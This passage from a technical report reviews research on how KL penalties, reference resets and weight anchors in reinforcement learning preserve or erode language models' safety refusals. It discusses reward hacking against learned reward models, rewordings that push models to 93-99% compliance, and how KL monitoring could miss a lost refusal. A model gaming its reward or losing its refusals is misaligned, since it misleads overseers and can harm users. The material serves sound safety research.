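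The other rewards changed the unsafe rate much more. Training on general chat raised it by 17 points on SORRY-Bench and 24 on AILuminate. A model can learn to help with whatever a user asks if a judge scores it on the quality of its help. Training on precise instructions cut the rate by about three quarters on SORRY-Bench, which is harder to explain because the reward comes from programs that check constraints on the response, not harm. Perhaps the model learned to write text that met the constraints but said little of substance, which the safety judge would count as safe. A low unsafe rate in a model like this isn't good evidence that it has learned to refuse.

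Prompt format may explain part of every difference from the base model. Latif and colleagues gave the base model each request as plain text to continue, but used chat formatting for the trained models. If the base model continues the request instead of answering it, the output counts as safe, and chat formatting makes such continuations less likely.

The increase after training on general chat also depends on the judge. Latif and colleagues separately had three language models judge answers from three of these checkpoints. The table gives the share of answers each judge rated unsafe.

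| Judge | Base model | Mathematics | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 50% | 46% | 67% |
| A GPT model from OpenAI | 33% | 41% | 31% |
| A Claude Opus model | 28% | 20% | 21% |

Of the three judges compared, only Claude Haiku, which was used in the main audit, found the general chat model less safe than the base model. The GPT model found the mathematics model less safe, while Claude Opus found both trained models safer. Across a wider set of answers, Haiku called about 23% unsafe, against 16% for the GPT model and 11% for Opus. In 134 of the 246 disagreements that the researchers examined, only Haiku called the answer unsafe, often because it discussed a harmful topic at length or was short and ambiguous. Haiku would therefore often do this with a chat-trained model that writes long, informative answers. SORRY-Bench's own judge also found the general chat model far less safe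 than the base model, which supports the direction of Haiku's result, but the size of the increase in unsafe answers is very uncertain.

Disagreement between judges also affects the results for the OLMo stages. Judges can agree that one model is much safer than another and still disagree on a difference of 3 or 4 points. DPO and reinforcement learning may also change the length and style of answers, so a judge sensitive to style could score safety differently partly because the writing changed.

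### Turning reasoning on without changing the model

A model's unsafe rate can change even when its weights stay the same. Users can choose whether Alibaba's Qwen3 models reason before answering or answer immediately. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 in both modes on the same harmful requests, combining the two benchmarks.

| Qwen3 size | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
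| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +5.7 points |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.1 |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +2.5 |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 |

Reasoning raised the unsafe rate at every model size, though the increase at 8B could be chance (p = 0.0535). With SORRY-Bench's own judge, the increases were much larger, between 14 and 22 points. When the researchers also counted an answer as unsafe if the visible reasoning contained harmful help, the increases ranged from 5.2 to 13.4 points.

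Qwen3 uses the same weights with reasoning on or off, so drift can't explain the difference between the two modes. This complicates comparisons of a model before and after reasoning training, because the trained model usually reasons for longer. If its unsafe rate rises by 5 points, some or all of the rise could come from the longer reasoning. Holding the weights closer to the original would reduce that part of the rise only by stopping the model from learning to reason at length. The final gaps of 3.7 and 5.6 points between OLMo's Think and Instruct models are within the range that switching reasoning on produced in Qwen3.

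A developer could separate the two effects by testing both checkpoints with the same limit on reasoning, or by making both answer immediately. Even then, the test needs complete answers. VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model derived from Qwen2.5-3B, got stuck repeating itself and never finished its answers to 435 of the 1,200 AILuminate prompts under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Of its finished answers, 18.3% were unsafe, compared with 15.5% for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B. Counting the unfinished answers as safe would lower its rate to 11.7% and make it look safer than the instruction-tuned model. In a later experiment on making the model refuse more often, the researchers sampled tokens at random instead, and it finished about 97% of its answers to a smaller set of prompts. They sampled eight responses per prompt because two greedy runs had ranked the same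 checkpoints differently.

Rewording the requests changes the results much more than reasoning does. Across the Qwen3 sizes, the most effective of 20 rewordings got the model to comply with 93% to 95% of SORRY-Bench requests with reasoning off and 98% to 99% with it on, as scored by the benchmark's own judge. The researchers didn't test the OLMo checkpoints with reworded requests, so the low unsafe rates of the Instruct models apply only to plainly worded ones. The two benchmarks were also public before OLMo 3 came out, and nobody has checked whether its training data contained their prompts.

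### Where refusals disappear in the reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, studied why reasoning models comply with requests that they seem to recognise as harmful. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal state whether it is about to refuse. The probe was trained on only 256 examples of refusals and ordinary answers, but it was more than 95% accurate on new examples. They then applied it to every token of a model's reasoning to get a refusal score at each point.

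In models with poor safety, the score rose as the model reasoned and then levelled off at about the same height as in much safer models. It fell sharply only at the last few tokens, the fixed sequence that closes the reasoning and begins the answer. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff, and it grew stronger in the deeper layers. When they cut the reasoning short and forced the model to answer, the cliff became smaller and the model refused more often.

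They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. Switching off about 3% of them reduced the share of successful attacks to below 10% in poorly aligned models. Fine-tuning on only the examples with the largest cliffs, under 2% of the usual safety data, restored about as much safety as using all of it. This suggests that these models keep much of what they need to refuse. Counting harmful answers doesn't show whether a model has kept this ability or lost it, although a model that has kept it should be much easier to repair.

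The cliff's location also matters for KL monitoring. If training changes only the last few tokens before the answer, KL averaged over thousands of reasoning tokens would barely rise when the model stops refusing, even if it is measured on harmful requests.

It is unclear how much of this applies to unpenalised reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues measured the cliff only in finished models, not before and after training. They examined it most closely in two models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning on R1's reasoning, and supervised training of that kind is known to damage refusals. Other reasoning models, including Microsoft's Phi and Qwen3 in reasoning mode, showed little or no cliff. But Qwen3's unsafe rate rose when Latif and colleagues switched its reasoning on, so reasoning must be able to weaken refusals in other ways too.

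Someone could make the missing comparison with OLMo 3 by repeating the 7B Think model's reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, using the same prompts and rewards, and auditing both models with several judges. The institute has published the data, code and checkpoints for every stage. Its original run took about 15 days, and a repeat on its improved system took six.

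## Resetting the reference or keeping some form of anchor

There are several compromises between a fixed reference model and no penalty at all. One keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reference model from time to time, so that training can keep changing the model. Others keep the original model as an anchor but apply it only to certain prompts, or to the weights instead of the responses. Refusals depend on whether anything still keeps the trained model close to the safety-tuned one.

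### How a reference reset works

NVIDIA's recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, ProRL, combines a weak KL penalty with reference resets. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) started with a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. They trained it on about 136,000 prompts in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and precise instruction following, all with answers that could be checked automatically. They set β to 0.0001, a tenth of the value in the Skywork experiment. In a short comparison, the model's token choices narrowed sharply under plain GRPO with β = 0. The small penalty and DAPO's higher clipping limit each reduced the narrowing, and the final recipe used both.

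A penalty measured from a fixed reference gets stronger as the model moves away, and NVIDIA's team found that it could come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. To see why in one dimension, suppose the model's behaviour is a bell curve with variance 1, and training shifts its centre. At a distance d from the reference, the KL divergence is d²/2, so the penalty is βd²/2 and pulls the model back with a force of βd. If the reward pushes outwards with a constant force g, the model stops where the two forces balance, at d = g/β. If g and β are both 0.1, it stops at a distance of 1, where the divergence is 0.5 nats.

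A reset copies the current model into the reference. The distance drops to zero, the pull disappears, and the model can move a further distance of 1 before it stops again. NVIDIA's team also cleared the optimiser's state, the running averages of past gradients that set the size and direction of each update. They reset when scores on a validation set fell badly or stopped improving, rather than on a fixed schedule.

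The recipe took eight runs and about 16,000 GPU hours. Near the end of the first run, training became unstable and validation scores fell. When the team continued that run without a reset, the model's score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply, but resetting let the model keep improving. In the third run, the model began repeating its answers without finishing, so the team added a penalty for unfinished responses. The team later doubled the number of responses per question from 16 to 32, reset twice more, and then doubled the length limit.

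*Scaling Up RL* reports average improvements over the starting model of 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding, 25.1% on science, 18.1% on following instructions and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The logic puzzle figure overstates the gain in reasoning, because the starting model often put its puzzle answers in the wrong format and scored badly even on simple arithmetic. It's also hard to say how much the resets contributed, because each one changed both the reference and the optimiser's state, and several coincided with new data, new rewards or more samples. The paper gives no final scores for a run of the same length with β = 0.

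### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

In theory, a reset does the same thing as a lower β. At the optimum, each stage multiplies every response's probability by e^(r/β) before rescaling, so i stages multiply it by e^(ir/β), the same as one stage with a penalty of β/i. In the earlier two-response example, the best model at β = 1 gave the right answer 23% of the time. After a reset and a second stage at β = 1, it does so 45% of the time, the same as after one stage at β = 0.5.

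Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and then show that real training doesn't follow it. They used a learned reward model to train models to summarise Reddit posts. In place of human judges, a larger reward model labelled the training preferences and scored the results. The table shows how often the larger model preferred a model's summary to a reference summary.

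| Model | Before RL | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets gave large gains in three of the four models. With Pythia 1B, no fixed value of β matched resetting. Lowering β once the reward had stopped rising also worked less well. So NVIDIA's explanation, that resets stop the penalty from dominating, can't fully account for the benefit.

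Their own explanation concerns reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing better at what the reward is meant to measure. They argue that this often happens at sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the weights changes the score a lot. At the start of each stage, the gradient spiked and the reward climbed quickly. The gradient shrank only after the reward had levelled off, and the reward model's errors on the current model's summaries shrank with it. Each new stage therefore started where the reward model was more accurate. If this is right, resetting early would lose the benefit, and resets require many extra training steps.

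The advantage did not carry over well to a second test on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and judged the answers. The table shows the share of comparisons won against reference answers.

| Qwen2.5 size | No penalty | Fixed KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
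| 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

Resetting the reference did worse than the fixed penalty at the two larger model sizes, though only the gap at 3B was large. Having no penalty was worst at every size. Gradient regularisation, which did best, penalises the size of the gradient and so steers training away from sharp peaks. It uses no reference model, so it does nothing directly to preserve behaviour that the reward ignores.

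The same paper clearly shows when a KL penalty matters. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics, starting from 37.5% accuracy. When the reward was a rule-based check, the penalty made almost no difference. Accuracy reached 72.4% with it and 72.9% without. They then replaced the check with a small language model that could see the true answer when grading. Accuracy fell to 1.9% without the penalty but rose to 55.5% with it. In a smaller model, the penalty helped much less, raising accuracy from 20.7% to 24.2%.

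This supports the argument that a reliable checker removes one reason for the penalty. It also means a recipe with β = 0 becomes riskier when its developer adds prompts whose answers a language model scores, though OLMo 3's developers did this for a fifth of their prompts and reported no over-optimisation.

### What a reset gives up

The one-dimensional example also shows how far a model can drift from the original when the reference is reset. Suppose each training step moves the centre of the bell curve by v = 0.1 in the same direction. The divergence between each model and the one just before it is v²/2 = 0.005 nats. After K = 100 steps, the centre has moved by 10, and the divergence from the original model is K²v²/2 = 50 nats. The 100 small divergences add up to only 0.5 nats, because divergence grows with the square of the distance. Resetting the reference every ten steps keeps the divergence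 measured by the penalty at or below 0.5 nats, however long training lasts.

Fifty nats is the extreme case, in which every step goes in the same direction. If the steps went in independent random directions in a high-dimensional space, they would mostly cancel, and the expected divergence after 100 steps would be 0.5 nats. The danger to refusals therefore comes from a small but consistent push against them, such as a reward the model loses whenever it refuses a harmless question that looks dangerous.

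Repeated resets can erode a safety-tuned model's refusals in steps, because each reset makes the weakened model the new reference. Suppose the model refuses a certain harmful request 99% of the time, and each stage of training moves its answers to that request by about 0.14 nats. In the first stage, the refusal rate could fall to 90%. After a reset, the same 0.14 nats allows a fall from 90% to 71%, and after another, from 71% to 45%. The final divergence from the original model is about 1.8 nats, so a fixed reference would have resisted the change far more strongly. A further reset would make recovery harder, because the penalty would then hold the model near 45%, and returning to 99% would mean a divergence of 0.74 nats.

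None of this would happen at the exact optimum, because every stage would preserve the odds between equally rewarded responses. Real training isn't exact, and a reset makes every accidental change part of the new reference. After the first reset, the safety-tuned model no longer enters the loss, and it affects training only through whatever the new reference has kept. Because a reset preserves gains in safety as well as losses, it would also protect the improvement if a model had become safer during training, as OLMo 3.1 Think did by its developers' scores.

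Elastic Resets, a method from 2023, repeatedly pulls the model back towards its starting point. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, training maintains a running average of the model's weights. At regular intervals, this average replaces the model, and a new average begins from the original weights. The resets should slow a steady drift, but also some of the learning.

### A penalty that depends on the prompt

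A developer can also keep the original reference and vary β across prompts. DeepSeek's team did this by subject when training DeepSeek-V3.2, with a weak or zero penalty on mathematics. This can help safety if the run includes harmful requests, because a high β on those requests can slow learning in mathematics only through the weights that both kinds of prompt share.

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary β automatically during supervised fine-tuning. For each batch, a safety signal s between 0 and 1 estimates how risky the examples are, and sets the weight on the KL term:

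$$\beta_t=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s_t$$

The ordinary training loss gets the remaining weight, 1 − β_t. If the limits were 0.1 and 0.9, for example, 90% of the weight would go to learning the task on a safe batch and to staying near the reference on a very risky one.

They tried two sources for the signal. One is a language model that scores the harmfulness of the responses. The other is a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state after the model has read the request and before it writes anything. The classifier separated harmful from harmless requests well, with an AUROC above 0.9 in every model family (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and it adds very little computation.

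The main test was deliberately hostile, training each model for 20 passes through 300 harmful examples and then measuring how often harmful requests succeeded. The fixed defence in the table is constrained fine-tuning, an earlier method whose constraint doesn't adapt to risk.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fixed defence | Adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 97.3% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
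| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 96.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 96.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 96.9% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 96.9% | 14.0% | 9.1% |

Both defences prevented nearly all the damage, and the adaptive one did clearly better in both Qwen models and Phi. The adaptive defence left every model close to its starting rate, and none ended up safer than it began. The model that started at 8.7% finished at 9.1%.

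In a mathematics run, this method would keep β at its minimum throughout, because competition problems are harmless and the signal would stay near zero. Goel and colleagues also show that fine-tuning on harmless instruction data made models less safe in several categories of harm, and a signal based on the content of the training examples would stay low on such data. The adaptive penalty protects against dangerous data, so a developer who also wanted protection against the side effects of harmless data would have to add harmful requests to the run on purpose.

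### When the reference is itself unsafe

Tightening the penalty on risky prompts works only if the reference handles those prompts well, and many reasoning models do not. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a 7B model DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning gave harmful answers to between 53% and 64% of the requests in three benchmarks. Using that model as the reference on harmful requests would preserve those answers.

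Chen and colleagues wanted to make such models safer with GRPO, rewarding safe responses to harmful requests, and found that training often had nothing to learn from. If a model answers a request safely with probability p, a group of G responses contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability

$$1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

If each response is safe with probability p, a group of eight has a 99% chance of containing both safe and unsafe responses when p is one half, but only an 8% chance when p is 0.01. GRPO gets no signal from groups that are all safe or all unsafe. In the paper's preliminary runs, about half of the groups were entirely unsafe.

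In such groups, only the KL penalty and any bonus for randomness still act on the model. Chen and colleagues work out the result when every response within reach is unsafe. The best distribution raises each of the reference's probabilities to a power and rescales them:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{a},\qquad a=\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_{H}}$$

Here λ_KL is the weight on the KL penalty (β elsewhere in this report) and λ_H is the weight on the randomness bonus. Suppose the reference gives three harmful answers with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. With the penalty alone, the exponent a is 1 and the model keeps those probabilities. With equal weights, a is one half and the probabilities become 70%, 22% and 7%. With the bonus alone, each answer has a probability of one third. The bonus makes the model's harmful answers more varied, but none of these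 settings makes the model safer.

Chen and colleagues' remedy applies the KL penalty only to harmless prompts, with the model from before safety training as the reference. Goel and colleagues' adaptive penalty is instead strongest on risky prompts. Both choices make sense because the starting models differed. Chen and colleagues' models were good at harmless requests, and the researchers wanted to change how they answered harmful ones. Goel and colleagues' models already refused nearly every harmful request, so their original behaviour was worth keeping.

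In an experiment on Qwen3-8B, the model trained with the harmless-only KL penalty wrongly refused 1.2% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, down from 6.6% without the penalty. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 79.9% to 80.6%. In this design, the KL penalty protected the model's helpfulness, while other parts of the method provided the safety.

One of those parts trains the model to make a given safe answer to each harmful request more probable. This amounts to reducing the forward KL from whatever produced the safe answers to the model. Like the correct responses that Huang and colleagues added to each group, it can teach the model answers it never samples. Removing this part raised the average error on the safety tests, which counts harmful answers and needless refusals, from 1.9% to 4.7%.

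If the reference model already refuses, reverse KL is a stricter limit than forward KL. In the earlier example, where the refusal rate fell from 99.9% to 50%, the reverse KL was 2.8 nats, while the forward KL would be 0.7.

*Safety Instincts* relies even more heavily on a safe starting model, since both its reward for low-entropy responses and its KL reference come from that model. Under attack, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 0.48 per token when it refused and 1.16 when it gave harmful help, so the reward strengthened refusals. In a model that complied confidently, the same reward would instead strengthen compliance. The reference still complied with some attacks, so a stronger penalty made the trained model less safe in the earlier sweep of β.

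### Anchoring the weights

Unlike a KL penalty, a limit on how far the weights move applies whichever prompts a run includes. Latif and colleagues tested such a limit while trying to make VibeThinker-3B refuse harmful requests again. They used evolution strategies, a training method that needs no gradients. At each step, it makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to their weights, scores each copy's answers, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. The anchor adds a pull towards the starting weights:

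$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\hat g_t-\alpha\lambda\,(\theta_t-\theta_{\mathrm{start}})$$

Here ĝ is the direction indicated by the scores, α is the step size and λ is the anchor strength. If ĝ stayed constant, the weights would settle ĝ/λ away from where they began, or keep moving if λ = 0. Ordinary weight decay has the same form, but pulls the weights towards zero.

They trained with λ = 10 and with λ = 0 on the same 30 prompts, half of them harmful. They then tested on 200 other harmful requests, sampled eight responses to each, and counted harmful help anywhere in the response, including the reasoning. MATH-200 is a set of 200 competition problems.

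| Model | Unsafe rate | MATH-200 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B before training | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Evolution strategies, λ = 0 | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Evolution strategies, λ = 10 | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The anchored model's unsafe rate was 3.8 points lower than the unanchored one's, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.1 points. The anchored model also lost less mathematical ability. The comparison with GRPO is much weaker evidence, because that run used 1,000 prompts instead of 30 and a different number of samples.

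Surprisingly, staying closer to an unsafe starting model produced a safer one. The starting model gave harmful help on these requests more often than Qwen2.5-3B, the instruction-tuned model it descends from, which did so 10.5% of the time. Latif and colleagues suggest that the anchor might preserve the model's internal representation of what to refuse, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation may be that, with only 30 prompts and random changes to the weights, much of each step is noise. An anchor shrinks old steps over time, so changes that later steps reinforce survive better than accidental ones.

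The interval reflects only the choice of test prompts. Each method had one training run, and the researchers had checked earlier versions on the same 200 requests. The same Claude Opus model supplied the training reward and judged the final test. The reward also favoured refusing. An anchor to a safety-tuned model during mathematics training would serve a different purpose. λ might have to be small for the model to learn long reasoning, and a small λ could also let its refusals change.

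### Which methods faced harmful requests

The table compares these experiments by the training that the model went through and by what the researchers then measured.

| Method | Training | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Resets, *Scaling Up RL* | Reasoning RL with automatic checks | Accuracy and following instructions |
| Resets, Ackermann and colleagues | RL with a learned reward model | Quality, as judged by another model |
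| Adaptive penalty, Goel and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning, including on harmful data | Harmful answers and usefulness |
| Penalty on harmless prompts, Chen and colleagues | Safety RL on reasoning models | Harmful answers, needless refusals and accuracy |
| Weight anchor, Latif and colleagues | Safety training of a reasoning model | Harmful answers and mathematics |
| Weak KL penalty, *Safety Instincts* | Safety RL on instruction-tuned models | Resistance to attacks and general ability |

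Only NVIDIA's resets were used in reasoning RL, and that team did not count harmful answers. The four studies that did count them used harmful training data or a reward that favoured safety. They show that an anchor can preserve refusals when the training data is harmful, or keep a model useful while it learns to refuse, but not how many refusals it would preserve during a long run on mathematics. NVIDIA's starting model would also have been poorly suited to measuring this, because it came from the same DeepSeek family in which Chen and colleagues found harmful answers to more than half of the requests.

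### Hardening the model before reasoning training

Every method so far works only if the team running the later training uses it, and someone who downloads an open model can set β to 0. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the earlier safety training instead, so that ordinary training afterwards does less harm.

They first measured the harm by training four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3B to 32B, and a Mistral model to be safe, then fine-tuning them on grade-school mathematics with a wide range of settings and no KL penalty. The safety reward fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, and it fell less in larger models. Most settings stayed below 0.3 nats per token, and around that point the models' helpfulness dropped too. This is direct evidence that mathematics training can weaken safety, and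 more so the further the model moves, but it comes from fine-tuning on a fixed dataset with short solutions. For a 300-token answer, 0.3 nats per token is 90 nats in total, far beyond the range where the KL bounds guarantee anything.

Their method, FRPO, asks how low the reward could fall if later training moved the model anywhere within a given KL divergence, and maximises that worst case. The mathematics turns this into a modified average of the rewards:

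$$-\lambda\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{-r(y)/\lambda}\big]$$

In this formula, λ sets how much weight bad responses get, and a very large λ gives the ordinary average. Suppose a safe response earns 1, an unsafe one earns 0, and λ = 0.1. A model that is safe 90% of the time scores 0.23, one that is safe 99% of the time scores 0.46, and one that is safe 99.99% of the time scores 0.88. Under the ordinary average, the last two would score 0.99 and 0.9999, so removing the rarest failures would barely raise the score. FRPO rewards removing them strongly and needs no more computation than GRPO.

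Removing rare failures helps against later drift, but only partly. By the data processing bound, a later change of 0.5 nats could raise an unsafe rate of 1% to 22%, and could still raise a rate of 0.01% to about 9%. FRPO also assumes that later training stays within its divergence limit on the safety prompts, and a mathematics run doesn't measure divergence on those prompts.

Sabbaghi and colleagues report that FRPO substantially reduced the loss of safety across several starting models, after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without hurting performance on the new task. Of these methods, it therefore comes closest to a test of refusals after unpenalised reasoning training. They also trained models for mathematics, a skill unrelated to safety, and then fine-tuned them to write code. The FRPO models kept 22% higher accuracy on competition mathematics than models trained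 with GRPO.
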